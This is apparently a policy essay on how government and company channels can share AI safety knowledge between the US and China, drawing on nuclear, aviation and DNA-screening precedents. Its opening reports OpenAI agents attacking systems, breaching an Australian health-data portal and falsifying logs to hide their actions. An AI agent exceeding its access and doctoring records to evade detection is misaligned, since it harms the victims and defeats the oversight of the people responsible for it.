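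OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack, and four from the victim's disclosure, to trace the attack to its own systems. That is much faster than diplomacy, but slow for a company looking for its own software. One reason may be that the agents falsified logs to hide their actions, as VOA noted. Even a developer with the best evidence may learn of an attack after the victim does.

OpenAI and METR published detailed reports on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI identified the agents. The EU's AI Office didn't start asking about such incidents until October.

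An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government portal for health data. Neither VOA nor The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports when OpenAI learned of the breach or when it warned the Australian government, so it's unclear from their accounts whether the company gave that warning quickly.

| Part of speed | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an event | OpenAI traced the July attack to its agents a week after it ended | They often depend on companies or victims to tell them |
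| Warning others | Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended | The US-Chinese channel may not be working yet |
| Agreeing on a response | The Frontier Model Forum took about 20 months to reach its information-sharing agreement | The US and China took four months to agree that an incident channel should exist |
| Compelling action | A company can stop only its own models | Washington made Anthropic disable two models within hours |

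The comparison in the third row is uneven. The Forum's members had to set up an organisation and write detailed terms, which they have since used. Trump and Xi agreed only on the idea of a channel. Still, companies seem to be fast mainly at things one company can do alone. When they need their rivals' consent, they can take as long as governments, partly because antitrust law makes them careful.

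Companies can also warn people in other countries directly. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business told the Apache Software Foundation, an American nonprofit, about a serious flaw in Log4j, a free and very widely used program. The warning led to a fix the following month. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't also reported the flaw promptly to the ministry. The suspension may make other Chinese companies hesitate to warn foreign organizations directly.

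### Reasons for official caution

Governments sometimes withhold information because they want to use it themselves. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft about it only in early 2017, after learning that someone had stolen its attack tool. Microsoft released a fix that March. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool against computers that didn't have the fix, including many in British hospitals. AI models can now find such flaws quickly, so intelligence agencies in both countries may be tempted to keep some of the most serious ones secret.

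Export controls also encourage caution. US rules generally exempt published information, but an engineer who explains an unpublished technique to a foreign colleague may need a licence. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that academics can consult public guidance on working with colleagues in rival countries, including lists of controlled items and sanctioned institutions. They describe how governments manage the same risks with each other as opaque.

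Several agencies may also have to approve a message or meeting. On 8 October a journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry when the new AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman told the journalist to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. In Washington, Bessent had to play down his differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions.

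Suppose five offices must approve a warning one after another, and each takes a day. The warning then goes out after five days. If each office also has a 10% chance of blocking it, about 41% of warnings are never sent.

Governments can avoid most of this by giving permission in advance. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where staff are on duty day and night to exchange notices in standard formats. An AI centre could do the same for incidents above an agreed threshold.

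The link to trade gives both governments another reason to hold back. UDN reported that officials were preparing November's AI dialogue within the trade consultations, as they had September's. This gives the dialogue senior negotiators and regular chances to meet. But the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and on 16 November Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. If the truce collapses, either side might suspend the AI dialogue to put pressure on the other.

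Each government also suspects the other's motives. Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as a trap, according to Sullivan. Some Americans expect Beijing to say that it is behind and then ask for concessions, the Los Angeles Times reported. They think China did this when it joined the World Trade Organization and when it negotiated with the Obama administration over cybersecurity.

According to Chow, former US officials defend the AI talks because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say less.

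### Safety knowledge that could help a rival

Bucknall and colleagues describe several ways cooperation on safety could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways, or help a rival catch up. It could reveal national-security secrets, a particular worry with tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It could also let one side sabotage the other, for example by hiding a backdoor in software they build together.

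RAND gives examples of safety methods that also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make it more useful or more loyal to the Chinese Communist Party. A test of hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack. Interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese developers because they have trouble getting advanced chips.

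Safer technology may also encourage riskier use. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. But RAND notes that US officials later hesitated to share the technology with Pakistan, partly because they feared Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it had better control over them. An army might similarly give more tasks to an AI system that had become more reliable but still wasn't reliable enough.

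Some of this caution only delays Chinese researchers, who may soon make the same discoveries themselves. RAND accepts this but argues that even a lead of a few months could matter if progress speeds up. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a developer with a six-month lead has models that can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival's can. If it doubles every seven months, the figure is about 1.8. Someone who expects very fast progress therefore has more reason to keep a useful technique secret, but also more reason to want the rival's models to be safe.

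The two analyses suggest different treatment for different kinds of knowledge:

| Knowledge | Main risk of sharing it | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of incidents | They may reveal a flaw that others can still exploit | Warn quickly, and leave out how to exploit it |
| Risk thresholds and safety procedures | Greater confidence may encourage riskier use | Share in most cases |
| Tools for verifying agreements | One side may hide a backdoor in them | Develop them jointly and let both sides inspect them |
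| Training methods that improve safety | They may also improve capability | Discuss what is public, and review the rest case by case |
| Tests for hacking or weapons knowledge | They may train a model or reveal secrets | Compare methods, but keep the questions secret |

RAND thinks it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. Bucknall and colleagues partly disagree, because they consider verification research one of the most suitable subjects for cooperation. They have the better case here, because neither country is likely to trust a verification tool that the other built alone. Keeping the research secret would therefore defeat much of its purpose.

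Governments protect very little by refusing to discuss published research. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. If officials exchange testing practices, as Bessent expects, they could start with methods that researchers in both countries have already published, since none of their reasons for secrecy would apply to those.

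### What companies keep secret

Companies can be at least as secretive as governments. Their most valuable secrets concern how they build their products. Anthropic, for example, keeps its models' architecture even from METR's embedded evaluators. This secrecy needn't stop a company from warning others, since it can usually describe what a model did without explaining how it trained the model.

Fear of liability is more likely to delay a warning. In late 2016 hackers took personal data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet, and told the public a year later, after a new chief executive had taken over. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's data security when the theft happened, and the company's former security chief was later convicted of obstructing that investigation. An AI company whose agent has broken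 into a hospital would be similarly tempted to stay quiet, because regulators and the hospital's lawyers could use an early admission against it.

Companies also keep vulnerabilities secret, often for good reason. Project Zero, a security research team at Google, normally gives the maker of a flawed product 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. An AI developer may likewise need time to block a jailbreak before attackers learn of it. But that justifies only a delay in publication, and the developer can still privately warn a competitor whose model has the same weakness.

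Officials can make companies less afraid to report. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, the US space agency, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before passing on the lessons. The aviation regulator usually does not penalize an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

A government could set up a similar scheme for AI companies, with reports going to CAISI or another body that cannot impose fines. It would work best for near misses, because a hospital that had suffered real harm would still expect compensation. The government couldn't offer the same protection abroad, and a company would have less reason to report openly if it thought its warning would reach Beijing with its name attached.

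## Whether official channels replace or strengthen industry channels

American pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because they want protection from the aviation regulator. They have information that the regulator lacks, and the regulator's powers give them a reason to share it. Official and industry channels for AI safety could support each other in a similar way. But official contact can also replace company contact. Google's engineers might stop talking to a Chinese developer because officials now do the talking, or because officials have forbidden it. A country that wants official cooperation would then have to weigh the benefits against the loss of contact between companies.

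### How official control can close industry channels

An engineer with a security clearance can see secret government information but can't share it without authorisation. Suppose a Google engineer helps with the classified cyber tests under the June order and learns which hacking ability worries officials most. She can't warn another member of the Frontier Model Forum unless its staff are cleared too. She may also avoid subjects she is free to discuss, because she can't be sure which details she learned from the classified tests. Cleared Americans must report many foreign contacts and usually need approval for private trips abroad, so she would have good reason to skip a safety conference in Shanghai. Chinese researchers face similar pressure, and in 2025 the authorities there reportedly told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States.

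Export rules can stop engineers from talking to foreign counterparts even when they have no secrets to reveal. After the US government put the Chinese company Huawei on its export blacklist in May 2019, some American engineers withdrew from technical standards meetings that Huawei attended, because their employers weren't sure what they could legally say. In June 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule that let them share technology for standards work without a licence. A similar permission for warnings about AI incidents would take little effort, but officials would have to see the need for it before engineers stop talking.

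State ownership gives officials the most direct control over who may talk to whom. The US law that put nuclear material in government hands in 1946 also cut off British scientists, some of whom had worked on the American bomb. The two governments didn't restore close cooperation on weapons until 1958. For much of that time, little official exchange replaced the contact the law had ended. Anyone who wants to replace industry channels with official ones therefore has to show that officials would set up the new channels.

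### How a threat of regulation can strengthen industry channels

Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for a government's threat to legislate if an industry doesn't regulate itself. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) studied voluntary environmental agreements at the European level and found that this threat made companies willing to regulate themselves.

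The threat of legislation works best when legislators are likely to act but would hold off if the industry's own rules proved good enough. Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million and has a 50% chance of passing. If self-regulation would cost the company $30 million and cut that chance to 10%, it is worthwhile because it saves an expected $40 million. If the law has only a 20% chance of passing, self-regulation can save at most an expected $20 million, so the company does better to wait. Self-regulation also doesn't help a company avoid a law that legislators will pass regardless.

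Threats of legislation can also backfire, as a credible EU threat did in Europe's intermodal freight industry, which moves containers between lorries, trains and ships. Threatened companies may put their effort into defeating the law instead of making it unnecessary. Each may also hope that the others will do enough to satisfy the government.

The White House made this kind of threat when it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards before it stepped in further. But Trump has opposed binding AI rules, so the companies may think a law is unlikely. The European Commission can already fine them, which makes its threats easier to believe.

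### US nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's requirements wasn't enough and the industry should also "set and police its own standards of excellence", as quoted in GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. James Ellis, who later led INPO, said the accident had exposed weaknesses in training and in how companies shared operating experience, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

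INPO's main tool is peer review. Around 1991 it sent a team to each plant about once every 17 months. The teams included experienced staff from other companies' plants and judged each plant against objectives stricter than the legal minimum. INPO rates plants from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but tells the companies' chief executives how their plants compare, so an executive with a badly rated plant is embarrassed in front of the other executives, who best understand what the rating means.

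The companies also have money at stake. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator in the country must contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The commentator Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the nuclear regulator, calls this a "suicide pact". He argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

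INPO has no legal authority over its members, so it sometimes needs the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. The NRC could close a plant but not easily replace its managers, and INPO's criticism had much more effect once the plant was closed.

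The NRC and INPO stayed separate, which probably encouraged plant staff to be frank with INPO's reviewers. The NRC's inspectors had to read INPO's reports at the plant, but couldn't take them away or use them as a basis for regulatory action. They also had to check that the company had told the NRC about every significant safety issue in the reports, so the company couldn't hide a serious problem from the regulator.

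However, the industry channel sometimes replaced the official one. GAO found that the NRC had dropped about 12 public notices over two years because INPO had already warned the companies. That was roughly 6% of the notices the NRC would otherwise have published, since it issued about 90 a year. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants when INPO sent out its own warning. The companies still learned of the problem, but the public didn't learn that it might affect other plants, because INPO's reports were confidential. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway.

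It is hard to tell how much INPO improved plant safety, because every US nuclear operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government tightened its own rules in the same period. Having two sets of inspectors also did not catch every problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, even though INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years.

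The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill still thought the combination of government regulation and an industry safety body was worth copying. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, said that an oil industry body like INPO would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). In *Safety is not proprietary*, the commission called for better government oversight and for the industry to transform its own safety culture.

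AI companies have a peer channel in the Frontier Model Forum, but no regulator can shut down a careless member and no law makes the other members pay for its mistakes. In those respects, the Forum is more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years than the nuclear industry's INPO. Congress could make all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster that one of them causes. That would give OpenAI a financial reason to check Google's safeguards, though large companies might also use the shared liability as an excuse to shut out smaller rivals.

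### Nuclear operators and governments across borders

After the Chernobyl accident, nuclear operators wanted a worldwide body like INPO, so they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, during the Cold War. Soviet plants belonged to a ministry and the main French operator belonged to the state, but their engineers could still review other operators' plants. State ownership therefore doesn't have to end contact between technical staff, provided the state allows it.

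The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers an official version of the same service. Since 1982 it has sent expert teams to review safety at individual plants when a government invites them. It had completed about 200 of these reviews by the late 2010s, and it usually publishes the results. A treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, also requires governments to report on their plants and answer one another's questions, but it sets no penalties.

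WANO has better coverage, because all the world's commercial nuclear operators belong to it and it reviews their plants regularly. Its reviews are confidential, which lets reviewers be blunt but prevents neighbouring countries from reading the findings. The IAEA's reviews are more useful to outsiders but less complete, because a government with something to hide can decline to invite reviewers.

Neither the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an industry body, nor the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty between governments, can force a plant to close. Tokyo Electric Power belonged to WANO when three of its reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011. WANO then made its reviews more frequent and broadened them to cover preparation for severe accidents. Governments were less willing to change. Switzerland proposed strengthening the convention's requirements for older plants, but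 in 2015 its members chose a non-binding declaration instead.

INPO can rely on one powerful regulator, whereas WANO's members answer to many regulators of very different quality. A worldwide equivalent for AI would have the same problem as WANO. American and Chinese engineers could review each other's safeguards, but the US government would have to act on criticism of OpenAI, and the Chinese government on criticism of DeepSeek.

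### Screening orders for DNA

Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could request part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian journalist ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA and received it by post. In 2009 five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The consortium now has Chinese members and estimates that it accounts for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

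| Scheme | Who has to screen | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium protocol, 2009 | Members | Suppliers that don't join |
| US guidance, 2010 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Suppliers that ignore it |
| US framework, 2024 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded researchers | Suppliers that sell only to other customers |

An attacker can choose a supplier that doesn't screen, so the unscreened 20% may carry most of the risk. Screening also costs money, which gives suppliers outside the consortium a small price advantage. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove both problems within a country. The American framework was narrower, requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened.

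In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Consortium members still had their own protocol, so the delay didn't leave the industry without a standard. The main advantage of keeping an industry channel under an official one is that companies can continue when the government changes policy.

Screening itself is imperfect. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The orders were legal and came from a real organisation, so suppliers may have had less reason to be suspicious than they would with an attacker. But if the software missed a sequence, screening would not help much, whether the supplier did it as a consortium member or to comply with a rule.

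Companies quickly repaired one such weakness. Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some suppliers' software no longer recognised them. They privately warned suppliers and US officials and worked with software makers on a fix before publishing in October 2025. The improved software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Officials could have required all suppliers to install it but would have struggled to write it themselves.

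### Track II talks and official ones

Industry channels can't do much to repair relations between governments, but Track II dialogues sometimes can, because former officials know what their governments might accept and can discuss it without committing anyone.

The clearest example followed China's suspension of military talks with the United States in August 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that Americans used informal Track II meetings to suggest which subjects renewed talks might cover and how senior the participants should be. They then took the ideas back to the official channel and negotiated there. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military contacts in November 2023. The informal talks helped settle the details, but the contacts resumed only when the two presidents wanted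 them to.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told KPBS that the 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the Track II level. He took part in such dialogues, so he knows them first-hand but also has a reason to value them. The United States had already adopted the principle for its own weapons in 2022. Informal talks may have made the idea familiar in Beijing, but neither government had to give up much to accept it.

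AI companies have joined some of these talks. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, with the knowledge of the American and Chinese governments. A company engineer can learn from such a meeting whether Chinese researchers worry about the same failures, even when a direct agreement with a Chinese developer would be impossible.

Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, argues in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that research dialogues survive political breaks because they don't need government money. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of a dialogue on AI since October 2019, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president. Participants also wrote a glossary of AI terms, with American and Chinese definitions side by side. Official climate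 cooperation, by contrast, shrank during Trump's first term because it depended on support from top leaders.

Li admits that the work rarely reaches policymakers, at least in Washington. Nobody has the job of passing the glossary's definitions to NIST. The people who attend the dialogues and those who brief Congress on competition with China mostly belong to different professional circles. Chinese participants are closer to their government, but their American colleagues can't always tell whether the Chinese participants are giving their own views. The Asia Society adds that US officials, including those at CAISI, haven't engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers.

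Li is right that the dialogues lasted, but a list of surviving dialogues leaves out any that quietly ended. Survival also doesn't show that a dialogue had any effect. Private funding protects a dialogue from a hostile government, but it also means that no official has to listen to it. Scott Kennedy, who runs economic talks with China at a Washington think tank, told KPBS that Track II can buy time and prepare the ground, but needs some support from both governments to work. Some participants complained that the Trump administration was less engaged than its predecessors.

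As a remedy, Li proposes appointing people to carry results from the dialogues to NIST and its Chinese counterpart, and recruiting more officials from among the participants. This seems worth trying because it would take few resources. However, Samm Sacks, who joined several AI dialogues in China in the summer of 2026, said people speak more candidly because they don't have to reach a public consensus. They might become more careful if they knew an official would receive a report of each meeting.

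### Four designs for combining the channels

Several current proposals try to combine company knowledge with government power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants regulation like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration. He would require models above a compute threshold to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a release only because of those risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

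The FAA relies on aircraft makers' employees for much of its certification work. Investigators criticised the FAA's supervision of that work after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency with too few experts of its own could come to depend on developers in the same way, while appearing to check them independently.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would leave more of the work to the industry. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes a standards body overseen by the federal government. Companies would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer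 could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

The proposed body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokers' self-regulator. A contributor to Lawfare had suggested something similar in April 2026, and Google published its own version in June. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that by July the White House was reviewing a plan that Bessent had helped develop. The plan would put the new body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA. The SEC is an odd choice for judging biological weapons risks, but it is the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate authority to self-regulatory bodies, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026).

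This design depends heavily on federal supervision. Most US brokers must join FINRA by law, the SEC approves its rules, and FINRA can fine or expel members. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel one broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't make the final decision on who may stay in business. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably need similar review.

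Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog running before the end of 2026. The closest equivalent, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is due later, will have no federal oversight, and can't make Meta follow its rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that critics share David Sacks's fear of regulatory capture. Exempting smaller models, as Hassabis suggests, would help startups until they began to catch up.

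Both proposals are mainly about American regulation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, starts from relations with China in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He argues for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own models safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The governments would exchange warnings and testing practices, and Track II talks would cover less sensitive subjects. A binding agreement would be welcome, but the plan does not depend on one.

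Sheehan doesn't assume that the two sides trust each other. If Chinese officials say they test for a risk, Americans needn't believe them, but could often find out by asking detailed questions whether the officials had thought seriously about it. He would share a safety technique even with an adversary if it made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He would end the talks if Beijing treated safety as something to trade for chips. This approach suits exchanging methods and warning of incidents. It does much less to limit development, because a government that fears losing the race may decide that it must speed up to stay secure. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough if the technology becomes more dangerous.

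The Asia Society expects a "layered" arrangement to develop over at least one to two years. Expert bodies would compare model evaluations. Diplomats and national-security officials would supervise those bodies and agree on narrow measures, starting with risks such as cyberattacks and biological misuse. The Asia Society also wants the governments to create a way for the Frontier Model Forum and developers to contribute.

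| Design | Who supplies knowledge | Who decides | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency with power to block models | Government testers or authorised private evaluators, with company data | The US government | The US government |
| Industry-funded body under federal supervision | The body's own staff, companies and national laboratories | The body, under federal oversight | The body at first through peer pressure, later through access to the US market |
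| AI safety in parallel | Experts in each country, through official and Track II talks | Each government separately | Each government at home, and nobody between them |
| Layered channels | Testing institutes, companies and Track II experts | Senior officials in both countries | Each government at home, with no agreed method between them |

None of these designs provides an enforcer between the United States and China. Axios reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed something like one, a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. That might influence a country that needs American models. But China has its own models, and Washington already denies it many of the chips it wants, so the forum would have little left to withhold.

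The designs can be combined. A supervised American standards body could send its engineers to the technical meetings that the Asia Society describes, while a federal agency kept the power to block a release. But those engineers would probably hold clearances and work with export-controlled material. Unless Washington gave them written permission to discuss agreed subjects with Chinese counterparts, the officials who wanted their advice could end up barring them from the meetings.
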